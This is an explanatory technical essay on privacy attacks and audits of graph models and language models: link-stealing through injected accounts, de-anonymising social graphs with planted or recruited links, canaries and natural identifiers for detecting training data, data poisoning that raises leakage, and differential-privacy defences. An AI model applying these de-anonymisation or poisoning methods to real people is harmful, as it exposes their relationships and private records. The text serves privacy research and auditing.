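*GRID* (Lou, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called Link-Infiltrator that exploits this. To find out whether Ben and Carla are linked, the attacker opens account *a*, links it to Ben and asks the model for a prediction about *a*. The attacker then opens account *b*, links it to Carla and asks about *a* again. If the prediction has changed by more than a set amount, the attacker concludes that Ben and Carla are linked and that *b* has affected *a* through that link.

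For example, suppose each node has one number, and every round it replaces that number with the average of its own and its neighbours' numbers. Account *b* starts at 1 and all the others start at 0. Ben and Carla have no other contacts.

| Round | *a* | Ben | Carla | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/9 | 5/18 | 5/12 |
| 3 | 1/18 | 7/54 | 29/108 | 25/72 |

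After three rounds, account *a* has a value of 1/18, or about 0.056. If Ben and Carla had no link, the value would still be 0. Real models are more complicated and usually have only one or two rounds. In some, however, a neighbour's weight depends on how many links it has, so a new link can have an effect one step further away.

Lou and colleagues point out that ordinary activity can mislead the attacker. Suppose Ben and Carla have no link, but between the attacker's two requests a stranger with a value of 1 links to Ben. In the calculation above, *a* would then end at 2/9, four times the value a real link between them would produce. The attacker would wrongly conclude that Ben and Carla know each other.

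The attacker must also be able to add nodes after training and get predictions about them. *Node injection link stealing attack* (Zari, Parra-Arnau and colleagues, 2023) studies the same setting, in which new nodes join the graph and anyone can request predictions. According to *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024), a related attack, LinkTeller, works only if the model's owner uses the complete graph for every request and lets the attacker ask about the same nodes repeatedly.

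The attacker knows the new accounts' positions from the start, so does not have to find them. The accounts are useful because they send a signal through other people's links and receive it back.

### How much the injected nodes add

Links can also leak without injected nodes. Linked nodes share information during the rounds, so the model tends to make similar predictions about them. On the citation network Cora, Lou and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.94 between linked nodes and 0.63 between unlinked ones, on a scale where 1 means the predictions have the same proportions. An attacker can therefore guess that nodes with similar predictions are linked.

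The table gives the AUC of this simple attack, and of Link-Infiltrator with and without the defence that Lou and colleagues propose. All results are for the same type of graph neural network. Citeseer, Cora and Pubmed are citation networks, while AIDS and ENZYMES contain chemical structures.

| Dataset | Similar predictions, no injected nodes | Link-Infiltrator | Link-Infiltrator with GRID |
|---|---|---|---|
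| Citeseer | 0.938 | 0.922 | 0.661 |
| Cora | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.665 |
| Pubmed | 0.865 | 0.893 | 0.655 |
| AIDS | 0.705 | 0.821 | 0.643 |
| ENZYMES | 0.634 | 0.857 | 0.644 |

Injecting nodes helped little on the citation networks, where similar predictions were already a good sign of a link, but much more on the chemical data, where similarity was less informative. The two attacks ran under different conditions, so small differences in the table mean little. None of the datasets is a social network, where the benefit of injecting nodes may depend on how much friends resemble each other.

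GRID adds noise to the probabilities that the model returns. The noise is meant to make linked nodes look only as similar as nodes several steps apart. It never changes which label is most likely, so the model's accuracy stays the same.

GRID was designed mainly to counter attacks that compare predictions, then adapted to injected nodes. With GRID in place on Citeseer, Link-Infiltrator still found 83.5% of the real links, down from 91.5%. But only 64% of the links it reported were real, down from 91%, because GRID's noise often changes a prediction when there is no link. GRID guarantees that the predicted labels stay the same, but the evidence that it protects privacy comes from experiments.

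Even without GRID, these attacks are less reliable than their high scores suggest. The published rates for Citeseer imply that about half the tested pairs had a link, and that the attack wrongly reported a link for about 9% of the others. In a network where only one pair in 100 has a link, about nine out of ten reported links would be false. An attacker would get more reliable results by testing pairs of people who already seem likely to know each other. Someone who finds a planted subgraph in an exact copy of the network doesn't have this problem, because they can read the links between targets directly.

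### What makes a plant dangerous

A plant endangers other people when it interacts with their data. In the social graph, the attacker links planted accounts to targets and must recognise those accounts to follow the links. Without the links, recognising the accounts would expose nobody else. When an attacker poisons training data, the planted examples change how strongly the model responds to someone else's record, and the attacker never needs to find those examples again. *Forget to Flourish* (2024) describes an attack that plants no data. The attacker tampers with a model before the victim fine-tunes it, so the fine-tuned model leaks more about the victim's data.

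Planted examples can expose some records without exposing others. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 250 pictures at once, with up to 4,000 planted examples, and the membership test became no more successful on pictures they had not targeted. They needed far more data to affect everyone's records. When the attacker supplied half the training set, as one of two hospitals training a joint model might, the test's true positive rate across all the other party's pictures rose from 9% to 16%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

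The model also trains on an auditor's canaries, so they could make real records easier to extract. A random string that resembles nothing else in the data probably has little effect on any particular customer's record, but canaries in the same format as customer records could have more. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that adding canaries can raise the exposure of other canaries in the same format, but they did not test whether real records are affected in the same way. Before adding such canaries to the training data of a model intended for release, an auditor could train two smaller models, one with the canaries and one without, and compare how easily real records can be extracted from each.

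Interaction can also protect people. *How Feasible is Augmenting Fake Nodes with Learnable Features as a Counter-strategy* (Mostafiz, Karim and Bertino, 2025) studies a defence in which the data holder adds fake nodes to the graph before training. These nodes change the model's predictions about the people around them, so similar predictions about two people no longer reliably indicate a link between them.

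The researchers illustrate this with three people, here called Ana, Bo and Cai. The model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6 of belonging to a certain class. Only Ana and Cai are linked, and their predictions are the closest, so an attacker who looks for similar predictions guesses the link correctly. After the data holder adds fake nodes, the probabilities might become 0.87, 0.65 and 0.55. All three are still more likely than not to belong to the class, but Bo and Cai now have the closest predictions, so the attacker guesses the wrong link.

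On three citation networks, this defence often balanced privacy and prediction accuracy better than defences based on differential privacy, but it did not work well against every attack.

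## Is planting necessary, or do natural signatures suffice?

After a graph or model is released, it is too late to plant accounts or canaries in its data, but the data may already contain a recognisable pattern. A few friends can look for the pattern of their own links in a social network, and an auditor can look for natural identifiers in a language model's training data. Natural identifiers are random strings, such as hashes, that were there before anyone planned an audit.

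### Friends who look for themselves

In the passive attack, a user recruits a few contacts after the release. They pool what they know about who in the group is linked to whom and which outsiders each member knows. They then search the graph as the walk-based attacker does, by extending partial matches and dropping any with the wrong degrees or links. The members may not form a path, but the organiser is linked to all the others, which gives the search a starting point.

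Backstrom and colleagues add a finer test. For each combination of members, the group counts the outsiders who have links to exactly those members and to nobody else in the group. Suppose Ruth recruits Sam and Tess, and they count as follows:

| Linked to | Outsiders |
|---|---|
| Ruth only | 31 |
| Sam only | 24 |
| Tess only | 40 |
| Ruth and Sam | 6 |
| Ruth and Tess | 1 |
| Sam and Tess | 0 |
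| All three | 2 |

Three nodes in the released graph can be Ruth, Sam and Tess only if they match all seven counts. The degree test is weaker because it checks only three totals. For example, it checks that Ruth has 40 outside contacts, but not that she shares six of them with Sam alone.

The counts also show whom the friends can identify. Only one outsider, Uma, knows Ruth and Tess but not Sam, so the node with those links must be hers, and the friends learn how many contacts she has. They cannot tell apart the six people who know Ruth and Sam. They would have to identify a second outsider to learn whether two outsiders know each other.

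On LiveJournal, Backstrom and colleagues formed groups from a randomly chosen user and that user's best-connected contacts. Groups of three or four often succeeded, but a high success rate required five members with the degree test or four with the finer counts. Groups that included random contacts did about as well. Once the graph was prepared, finding a group of six took less than a tenth of a second on average.

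These groups identified few other people. Four members can form 15 combinations and six can form 63, which limits how many outsiders they can identify, and the actual numbers were typically much smaller. Seven planted accounts exposed many more people because the attacker linked each target to a different combination of those accounts. A group of friends has to rely on its existing contacts, many of whom know only one member.

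No theorem guarantees that a group of friends will have a unique pattern of links, since they did not choose their links at random. They need a guarantee less than an active attacker does, because they can wait for the release and count the matches. In an exact copy of the network, the friends' own nodes always match, so if the search finds only one match, it is the right one.

The friends need to know all their own links, which is difficult in some networks. If a link means that two people exchanged messages, each person can look up their own. But if it means that one person has the other in an address book, a user may not know who has listed them. The friends can still succeed if the data holder releases the direction of each link, because each of them knows whom they have listed.

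### Adding links but no accounts

The semi-passive attack lets the friends choose their targets. Before the release, they look for a combination that no outsider has, such as Sam and Tess. If Sam and Tess each add a link to Victor, a stranger to all three friends, he becomes the only outsider with that combination. Once the friends have found themselves in the released graph, they can find him too.

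Each new member roughly doubles the number of combinations, and on LiveJournal the number of people exposed grew exponentially with group size. Groups that targeted as many people as possible also tended to locate themselves in the data more often. This attack still involves planting links, but only between existing users, so a data holder looking for fake accounts would find none.

### Why ordinary text makes a poor signature

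An author trying to find out whether a model was trained on their published book has a harder problem than the friends, who already know that they are in the graph. Because the book may not be in the training data, the author also needs to know how the model would respond to it without having been trained on it.

An accusation that a model was trained on a book is convincing only if the test behind it has a low false positive rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this rate is usually impossible to determine. Measuring it directly would mean retraining the model without the book. Researchers often use text written after the model's training as a substitute, but newer text differs from older text in other ways.

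*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem using a membership test based on the least likely tokens in a passage. The test distinguished Wikipedia text from before 2023, which the Pythia models could have trained on, from later text with an AUC of about 0.7. When both sets came from the same period, the test did little better than chance. The researchers then replaced the older text with Wikipedia passages from the same period that the models had not trained on, and the AUC was 0.7 again, so the test was responding to the age of the text.

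Maini and colleagues proposed *dataset inference*, which tests whether a model was trained on a whole collection of text. It combines several weak membership scores over about 1,000 passages and compares the results with those for unpublished passages from the same source, such as an author's drafts. With suitable comparison text, it correctly identified every part of the Pile, a public training dataset, and gave no false positives.

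Few authors have such drafts, and even good drafts can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues point out that publishing a text can change what other people write. If reviewers quote a novel, a model may learn some of its sentences from the reviews, but nobody has quoted the drafts.

In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) generate the comparison text with another model. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reports that, for collections the size of a typical benchmark, a classifier could easily tell the real text from the generated text without using the suspect model. Just over 60% of the results across all the detection methods in that study were correct.

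### Strings with a known generator

Random strings avoid the difficulty of finding comparison text. A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string that looks random. SHA-1, for example, produces 40 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. Programmers use hashes to identify versions of files, so hashes are common in code and discussions of it.

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, tested whether BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, had memorised hashes from the forum network Stack Exchange. They compared its loss on each hash with its losses on random strings of the same form. They could reliably detect a single hash only when it occurred at least 90 times in the training data, although one 128-character hash stood out strongly after 12 occurrences.

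Rossi and colleagues, in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, pool many strings instead of relying on one. Besides hashes, they use Ethereum addresses and the random numbers that identify versions of Java classes. For each real string, they generate 127 controls with the same length and pattern of capitals, and put each into the same surrounding text. For example, one passage comes from a biology paper that gives the SHA-1 identifier of some archived software, and each control passage replaces that identifier with a generated 40-character string.

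These new strings can serve as control canaries even though nobody set them aside before training. Each of the 128 strings was equally likely to be the one in the original text, so if the model has never seen the real one, that string is equally likely to take any rank, as with a planted canary. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that if someone draws a string uniformly from *N* possibilities, independently of the model, the chance that it ranks in the top *k* is at most *k*/*N*.

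Natural identifiers do not always meet the independence condition. Wei, Wang and Jia mention the hash of an empty file, which is always the same and appears in error messages and code. A model could recognise it without having trained on the document under suspicion. A writer who draws a new canary and publishes it in only one place largely avoids this problem.

### One hundred strings

Rossi and colleagues used their strings for dataset inference. They trained a classifier to combine several membership scores, ranked each real string among its 127 alternatives, and tested whether the ranks were evenly spread. They ran this test on three Pythia models trained on the Pile and on OLMo 7B, trained on another public dataset, Dolma.

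With 100 real strings from each source, the test flagged every training subset it was tried on, at *p*-values below 0.01. It flagged none of the test sets, where *p*-values ranged from 0.07 to 0.96. But there were only seven test-set results, and a method with a 10% false positive rate would produce no false positives in seven independent trials almost half the time.

Individual strings were much harder to detect. The table shows results for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, with AUC computed from the model's loss, the simplest membership score.

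| Source of the strings | AUC for single strings | *p*-value for 100 strings |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 0.718 | 0.0031 |
| Hacker News | 0.605 | 0.0001 |
| PubMed Central | 0.506 | 0.0001 |
| Stack Exchange | 0.503 | 0.0001 |
| GitHub, not in the training data | 0.511 | 0.8182 |

With 100 strings, chance typically shifts an AUC by about 0.03, so the loss on its own cannot explain the *p*-value for Stack Exchange. The classifier must be using information in the combination of scores, or in the spread of the ranks, that the AUC does not capture. GitHub had the clearest single-string signal but the highest *p*-value of the four training sources. A low *p*-value is therefore evidence that a model was trained on the strings, but a poor guide to how strongly it memorised them.

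The comparison also fails if the new strings differ systematically from the real ones. Rossi and colleagues showed this by swapping upper-case and lower-case letters in the generated strings. The test then falsely indicated training on strings that the model had never seen, with a *p*-value of about 10<sup>−54</sup>, compared with 0.98 for the correct generator. A model that assigns higher probability to lower-case letters in a hash will also assign higher probability to the real string than to an upper-case alternative, whether or not it has seen the real string before. Making the generated strings one or two characters too long or too short did less harm and caused no false positive at the 0.01 threshold.

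The researchers also compared natural identifiers with planted canaries by fine-tuning the 1-billion-parameter Pythia on 100 strings of each type. The natural identifiers gave stronger evidence than planted strings of 32 random hexadecimal characters but weaker evidence than planted strings of 32 random letters, so natural strings were not much worse than planted ones once they were in the training data.

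### Choosing among more than two candidates

Natural identifiers can also provide a lower bound on ε. In the one-run audit, each guess was either "included" or "left out". Here the auditor guesses which of *c* candidates is the real string, and the other *c* − 1 are generated.

All the candidates are equally likely at first. Under pure differential privacy, seeing the model can make one candidate at most e<sup>ε</sup> times as likely as any other. In the most favourable case for the guesser, the top candidate has a weight of e<sup>ε</sup> and each of the others has a weight of 1. The probability that the top guess is right is therefore at most

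$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{c-1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

With *c* = 2, this is the same formula as for a guess about a coin flip. (Here ε limits the effect of replacing one record with another, which can be up to twice the ε for adding or removing a record.)

Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and all are right. As before, 95% confidence requires *p* to be at least 0.9705. Solving the formula for ε gives

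$$\varepsilon = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln(c-1)$$

The first term is about 3.5. With two candidates, as in the one-run audit, that is the whole bound. With 32 candidates, the second term is ln 31, or about 3.4, which raises the bound to 6.9. The bound is higher for the same number of right guesses because each is much less likely to be luck. Even 50 right guesses out of 100, which is no better than chance with two candidates, would give a bound of about 3.1 with 32.

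More candidates also make the right answer harder to pick, so the gain in practice depends on the model. Rossi and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They took 197 identifiers from a part of the Pile that the models had not trained on, then fine-tuned the models on them with DP-SGD. The table gives the average lower bounds for the largest model.

| ε guaranteed in training | 2 candidates | 8 candidates | 32 candidates |
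|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.09 | 2.18 |
| No guarantee | 0.98 | 2.33 | 3.78 |

Using 32 candidates gave the highest bound in every row, but the audit was still loose. If a developer claimed an ε of 5 but had trained with no privacy protection, the audit would give a lower bound of 3.78. This is compatible with the claim, so the audit would not reveal the fault.

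The researchers used fine-tuned models because no openly available language model had been pretrained with differential privacy. They chose the strings and inserted them into the training data themselves, so the experiment tests the mathematics and the detection method, but not how well the audit would work on a large model whose developer had trained it without an audit in mind.

### What each method needs

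The friends in a social network need to know only their own links, and they learn something new about other people. An auditor who uses natural identifiers must already have the suspect text, know how to generate similar strings, and have access to the model's probabilities. The auditor learns whether the text was in the training data, but nothing new about its content.

The text must also contain enough random strings. Rossi and colleagues found 13,182 in the GitHub part of the Pile but only four in its Enron e-mails and two in Dolma's collection of books. They suggest creating identifiers for other kinds of text. In a school maths problem about selling clips to 48 friends, for example, the auditor could change the 48 to 46 and adjust the answer. But a person chose the original number, perhaps because it was easy to halve, so the alternatives may not have been equally likely.

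Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, describe a way to audit a model using ordinary text. The auditor collects passages known to be in the training data and others known not to be. A separate classifier estimates, from the text alone, how likely each passage is to be in the training data. The audit then gives no credit for guesses that could have been made from the text alone.

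This correction can be large. For a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned for 150 passes through its data, an uncorrected audit gave a lower bound of 1.86 on μ, the measure of separation used earlier for canary scores, while the most cautious corrected bound was 0.67. When Cebere and colleagues compared Enron e-mails with a collection of spam, the classifiers could tell the two apart almost perfectly, and the corrected bound fell to zero, leaving nothing that the audit could attribute to the model.

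Natural identifiers therefore suit code and technical forums much better than novels or private e-mail. A novelist who wants to test future models has good reason to plant a signature, such as a copyright trap or an invented fact, before publication. In a social network, most users already belong to a group that could locate itself in the anonymised graph, but anyone who wants to identify a particular stranger still has to add links before the graph is released.

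## What does a failed search show, and does differential privacy answer both threats?

An attacker who finds the planted accounts and follows their links shows that the released graph exposes people, and an auditor who detects a canary shows that the model retains some of its training data. A failed search may mean that the graph or model is well protected, but it may also mean that the search method was too weak, the signature too hard to recognise or the attempts too few.

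### Reasons for a failure

In social graphs, researchers mistook a weak search for protection until Mauw and colleagues showed that an error-tolerant search could still succeed.

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from machine learning. A defence called HAMP replaces an image classifier's confidence scores with scores computed from random noise, without changing the predicted label. An attacker who relies on confidence therefore learns little. Modi and colleagues reproduced an attack that uses only the labels. It shifts or flips a picture in 18 ways and records which versions the model still labels as expected. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this attack detected 28.5% of the mislabelled canaries.

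A good search can also fail because the signature is poor. By the earlier estimate for LiveJournal, a pattern of five accounts would have about seven accidental copies, so the attacker would find several matches and could not tell which was right. For models, Modi and colleagues often used a blank picture as a canary, but the equivalent all-zero input did not work for a network trained on shopping records because it sends no signal through that network. An auditor who used one would find nothing even if the network leaked badly.

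The number of trials matters too. A graph attack that works 60% of the time fails four times in ten, so a single failure is weak evidence. In a strict audit of classifiers trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Modi and colleagues obtained a lower bound on ε of 0.18 from 400 models and 0.89 from 1,000 models trained with the same procedure.

Finally, a search may fail because the protection works. K-Match, which makes every node in a graph structurally indistinguishable from several others, stopped even the error-tolerant search. When Dagréou and colleagues trained classifiers with a proven ε of 1, every type of canary gave a bound close to zero. Both methods have a proven limit on what an attacker can do, and the failed attacks are consistent with that limit.

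Repeated failures limit how often one particular attack can be expected to work. If an attack succeeds at least 1% of the time, the chance of 300 independent failures in a row is at most 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. After 300 such failures, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time. This limit doesn't apply to other attacks, which might succeed on the first try. It also helps to try the attack on an unprotected graph or model, because if it fails there too, its failure on the protected one isn't evidence that the protection works.

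### Why not block the known attacks?

Backstrom and colleagues argued that protection has to start from a precise statement of what counts as a breach, what the attacker can do and compute, and what the attacker already knows. They expected readers to look for ways to stop the walk-based and cut-based attacks instead, which they thought would miss the point. A data holder who blocks one search method has not defined a breach or specified the attacker's abilities and knowledge. The error-tolerant search, published 11 years later, supports their warning.

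Backstrom and colleagues recommended differential privacy because its guarantee does not depend on the attacker's knowledge or computing power, but they knew of no good way to apply it to the release of a whole graph. In the methods available at the time, the data holder kept the graph and answered researchers' questions about it, adding noise to each answer. The noise had to grow with the number of questions. Anyone with a copy of the graph can use it to answer any question about it, and earlier results had shown that answering too many questions too accurately destroys privacy. Backstrom and colleagues therefore described private graph release as an open problem.

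*SoK* (D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere, 2026) lists 37 solutions that researchers have since proposed. In 24 of them, the data holder measures some properties of the graph, adds noise to the measurements and generates a new graph from the results. No node in the new graph has to correspond to Ben or Carla, so an attacker can't simply follow a planted account's links to them. However, only five of the 37 protect whole people, and one of those five protects them in groups. Nearly all the others protect individual links or the numbers attached to those links.

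### One link or one person

*Analyzing Graphs with Node Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan, Nissim and colleagues, 2013) compares two forms of differential privacy for graphs. A record is a single link under *edge privacy*, and a person together with all their links under *node privacy*.

Edge privacy is meant to hide whether Ben and Carla are linked, but it may reveal the general pattern of Ben's relationships, such as roughly how many contacts he has. Node privacy hides that pattern too. *Learning Privately from Graphs* (2026) points out that node privacy implies edge privacy, but not the reverse.

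Node privacy, the stronger guarantee, can require far more noise than edge privacy. Suppose a data holder publishes the number of links in a network of *n* people. One link changes the total by 1, so edge privacy needs noise with an average size of only 1/ε. But one person could be linked to everyone else, so node privacy needs an average size of (*n* − 1)/ε. For LiveJournal at ε = 1, that is about 4.4 million, or nearly 6% of the network's 77 million links. The same amount of noise would hide the number of links within a small town.

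Kasiviswanathan and colleagues reduce the noise by limiting how many links each person can have. If the limit is 1,000, one person can change the total by at most 1,000. The simplest way to enforce the limit is to discard everyone above it, but then a newcomer who links to many people with exactly 1,000 contacts pushes them all over the limit and so removes them from the data. The researchers therefore estimate how close the graph is to such a change and adjust the noise to match. They also designed more accurate methods for particular statistics, such as the number of links or triangles.

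Their methods publish statistics about a graph, which is easier than publishing a graph that researchers can use for any purpose. For the related problem of training models on graph data, *Learning Privately from Graphs* says that strong algorithms for node privacy are not yet known.

### What the guarantee means for seven accounts

In the LiveJournal trials with the higher range of degrees, the seven planted accounts had about 294 links in total. To see how well differential privacy would hide them, we need its guarantee for groups of records.

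If changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, then changing *k* records, one after another, can multiply it by at most e<sup>*k*ε</sup>. This weaker guarantee is called *group privacy*. The table applies it with ε = 0.1, which is a strong guarantee for one record. Ben is assumed to have 35 links, the LiveJournal average.

| Change to the graph | Maximum factor with edge privacy | Maximum factor with node privacy |
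|---|---|---|
| Remove the link between Ben and Carla | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Remove all of Ben's 35 links | 33 | 1.1 |
| Remove all 294 links of the planted accounts | about 6 trillion | 2.0 |

A factor of 6 trillion is no limit in practice, so edge privacy does not guarantee that the attacker will fail to find the planted accounts. D'Silva and colleagues list fake accounts among the known vulnerabilities of private graph releases. With node privacy, seven accounts count as seven records however many links they have. The factor is then 2, so the released graph can give only weak evidence that the accounts were ever in the network.

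But the attacker already knows about the planted accounts and wants to learn whether Ben and Carla are linked. The planted accounts are the same whether or not that link exists, so planting more of them does not weaken the guarantee in the first row. Under that guarantee, an attacker who knows every other link in the network and starts out 50% confident that Ben and Carla are linked can become at most 52.5% confident.

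Edge privacy protects Ben's relationships as a whole less well. To reduce the factor for all 35 links to 1.1, the data holder would have to set ε to about 0.003, or a tenth of that for someone with 350 links. Node privacy gives both people the same protection.

### When one link gives away another

The limit of 52.5% depends on the attacker knowing every other link. An attacker who knows less does not necessarily learn less, and edge privacy does not always stop someone from inferring a single link, although many papers say it does. *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy* (Hehir, Niu and Slavković, 2025) shows this with a counterexample that uses a count of links with added noise.

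Suppose Ben and Carla work in different teams of 20 people. The attacker knows that the company either merged the teams, which linked everyone in one to everyone in the other, or kept them apart, with no links between them. The attacker also knows the rest of the network. A merger would add 400 links. At ε = 0.1, the average size of the noise in the published total is only 10, so the attacker can tell almost with certainty whether the merger happened, and therefore whether Ben and Carla are linked.

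The data holder has kept the guarantee. The two possible graphs differ by 400 links, so group privacy allows the probability of an output to differ by a factor of up to e<sup>40</sup> between them. The problem is that the link between Ben and Carla never changes without other links changing too.

Node privacy would help here, because changing the links of the 20 people in Ben's team is enough to turn one graph into the other. The maximum factor would be e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, which is still well above the 1.1 for a single record. Some methods assume that only a limited number of links depend on one another, and add enough noise to protect a group of that size. D'Silva and colleagues review one method that allows for groups of up to 25, but describe the general problem of dependent records in graphs as unresolved.

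Hehir and colleagues distinguish between what a release reveals because of a person's data and everything it reveals about that person. Differential privacy limits only the first. In a table of patients, it is clear which row belongs to Ben, but in a social graph, his link to Carla belongs to both of them, and their friends' links may reveal it.

### Clipping and noise

Developers of language models also have to choose what counts as a record. If they protect each e-mail with an ε of 1 and a customer's phone number appears in ten e-mails, the factor for all ten is e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for a repeated secret than for one that appears once, just as it was for the planted accounts when each link counted separately.

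At every step, DP-SGD shortens each example's gradient *g*<sub>i</sub> to a length of at most *C* and adds noise before updating the model's parameters θ:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right)$$

Here the sum covers a random batch of examples, η is the learning rate and *B* is the expected batch size. Suppose *C* is 10 and a canary's gradient is (30, 40), which has length 50. Clipping shortens it to (6, 8). If the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of 10, the canary's contribution is hard to distinguish from the noise. The original gradient would stand out from that noise, and even the clipped gradient would leave an exact trace if no noise were added.

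Each step can still leak a little, so the developer adds up the possible leakage over the whole run to calculate ε. More noise gives a smaller ε but usually a less accurate model.

### The early canary results

In experiments published in 2019, Carlini and colleagues tested this defence on their small model of financial news. They added one canary to the data and trained with different amounts of noise.

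| ε | Loss on new text | Exposure of the canary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |
| 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| 200 million | 1.32 | 3.2 |
| 1 billion | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| No differential privacy | 1.17 | 31.0 |

Exposure fell from 31.0, high enough to extract the canary, to values common for a canary that was not in the training data. Such a canary has about a one in nine chance of an exposure of 3.2 or more. Training took 10 to 100 times as long, and the loss was at least 8% higher.

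An ε of 1 billion gives no meaningful guarantee, since it allows probabilities to change by a factor with more than 400 million digits. The canary's exposure was still low, and Carlini and colleagues concluded that a little noise combined with clipping does much to prevent memorisation. The models' slightly poorer learning cannot fully explain the low exposure, because a model trained with a simpler optimiser and no differential privacy had a much higher loss, 1.86, yet the canary's exposure was 9.5.

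The results at ε = 0.65 and ε = 1 billion look alike but support different conclusions. At 0.65, the proof limits every possible attack, so someone who starts at even odds about whether a record was in the training data can become at most about 66% confident. At 1 billion, the only evidence of safety is that one kind of test did not detect one canary in one small model.

Such evidence can be misleading, as Mitchell and colleagues found when some of their generated e-mails gave a clear sign of leakage but random tokens did not.

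### A defence that removes the canary

A gap between a proved ε and an audited lower bound can mean that the proved value is too high or that the audit is too weak. Under favourable conditions, audits of DP-SGD have come within about 30% of the proved value, which suggests that this value is not much too high for an attacker with that much access. In a paper of August 2026, Modi and colleagues propose that developers try to reduce the audited bound as well as the proved one. They describe a filter that deliberately widens the gap by lowering the audited bound without changing the proof.

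The filter gives each training example a score, such as the largest number in its gradient. After each pass through the data, it removes the highest-scoring examples from the rest of training, typically five from each class. Canaries tend to have unusual gradients, so the filter usually removes them before the model memorises them.

Removing data according to its content could leak information. Modi and colleagues avoid this by computing each score only from the example and the current model, which training has already made private. Suppose two datasets differ by one example, with scores 9, 7, 5, 3 in the first and 7, 5, 3 in the second. Removing the two highest-scoring examples from each leaves 5 and 3 in the first and 3 in the second, so the datasets still differ by one example. The researchers prove that this holds in general, so the usual calculation of ε still applies.

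They tested the filter on classifiers for images and shopping records, not on language models. For each audit, they trained 200 models with the canary and 200 without it. The table shows the lower bounds for two image datasets when the proved ε was 10.

| Canary | MNIST, no filter | MNIST, filter | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture altered to fool the model | 3.03 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
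| Mislabelled picture | 2.45 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Picture built from the rarest kind of variation | 3.46 | 0 | 2.93 | 0 |

Over 100 passes, the filter removed 8.3% of the pictures in MNIST and 10% of those in CIFAR-10. Across 25 combinations of data, model and proved ε, accuracy fell by more than 1.5 percentage points only once, from 87.7% to 83.1% on the shopping records.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. For a blank picture on MNIST, one experiment gave a bound of 3.71 without the filter and 0 with it, while another gave 2.45 and 0.59. On CIFAR-10, the bound for a blank picture was 0.46 without the filter, and experiments with apparently the same filter settings gave 0, 0.36 and 0.43.

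These figures also rely on two shortcuts that are common in audits and tend to raise the bound. The researchers chose the best threshold on the same models they tested it on, and they assumed that the scores followed bell curves. When they chose the threshold on half the models and tested it on the other half, without assuming bell curves, the bound for the blank picture in the smaller CIFAR-10 network was 0 with or without the filter. A strict audit of this size therefore could not tell the two training methods apart.

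Even a reliable bound of zero would mainly show that the filter had removed the canary, while most of the real records were still in the training data. Modi and colleagues therefore trained 1,000 MNIST models and audited the other training pictures as well. With the filter in place, no picture gave a bound as high as the canary had given without it. They think either the true ε is smaller than the theory suggests or current audits are missing something, and they do not claim that the result proves the models safe.

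The researchers also found that the filter can be made to increase leakage. An attacker who can insert gradients directly adds 500 canaries that push a parameter in one direction with a strength of 1, and 600 that push it the other way with a strength of 5/6, so the two groups cancel out. If the filter removes the stronger group, the weaker one becomes visible, and the bound for the canaries as a group rises from 4.43 to 27.26. This bound can exceed the proved ε of 10 because that ε covers only one record. The researchers could not reproduce the attack using ordinary inputs.

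The filter also affects people with unusual data more than others. In a test with coloured digits, where 5% of the pictures in each class had the less common colour, it removed 21% to 28% of those pictures and less than 1% of the rest. The model then became less accurate on pictures with the less common colour.

### Attack tests as evidence of anonymity

Developers in the European Union have a legal reason to show that a model does not reveal its training data. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies only to personal data, so it does not cover a truly anonymous model. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's data protection authorities, addressed this in an opinion on AI models, dated 17 December 2024 according to the law firm CMS's summary, *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*.

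The developer must provide evidence that the likelihood of someone extracting personal data from the model, or obtaining it through queries, is "insignificant", according to *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Failed attacks can form part of that evidence. Fox Rothschild's *How anonymous is your AI model* (2024), another law firm summary, says that the tests should cover widely known, state-of-the-art attacks, including membership inference, reconstruction and the regurgitation of training data. Testing only an outdated attack would therefore not be enough.

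Slides from the EDPB's secretariat (2025) list attack tests alongside three other kinds of evidence: the model's design, including how the developer selected and prepared the data; internal or external audits; and documentation. This fits the technical findings, because a canary test can reveal that a developer's privacy measures do not work, but if it finds nothing, the regulator still needs to know how the developer trained the model and what, if anything, the developer has proved about it.

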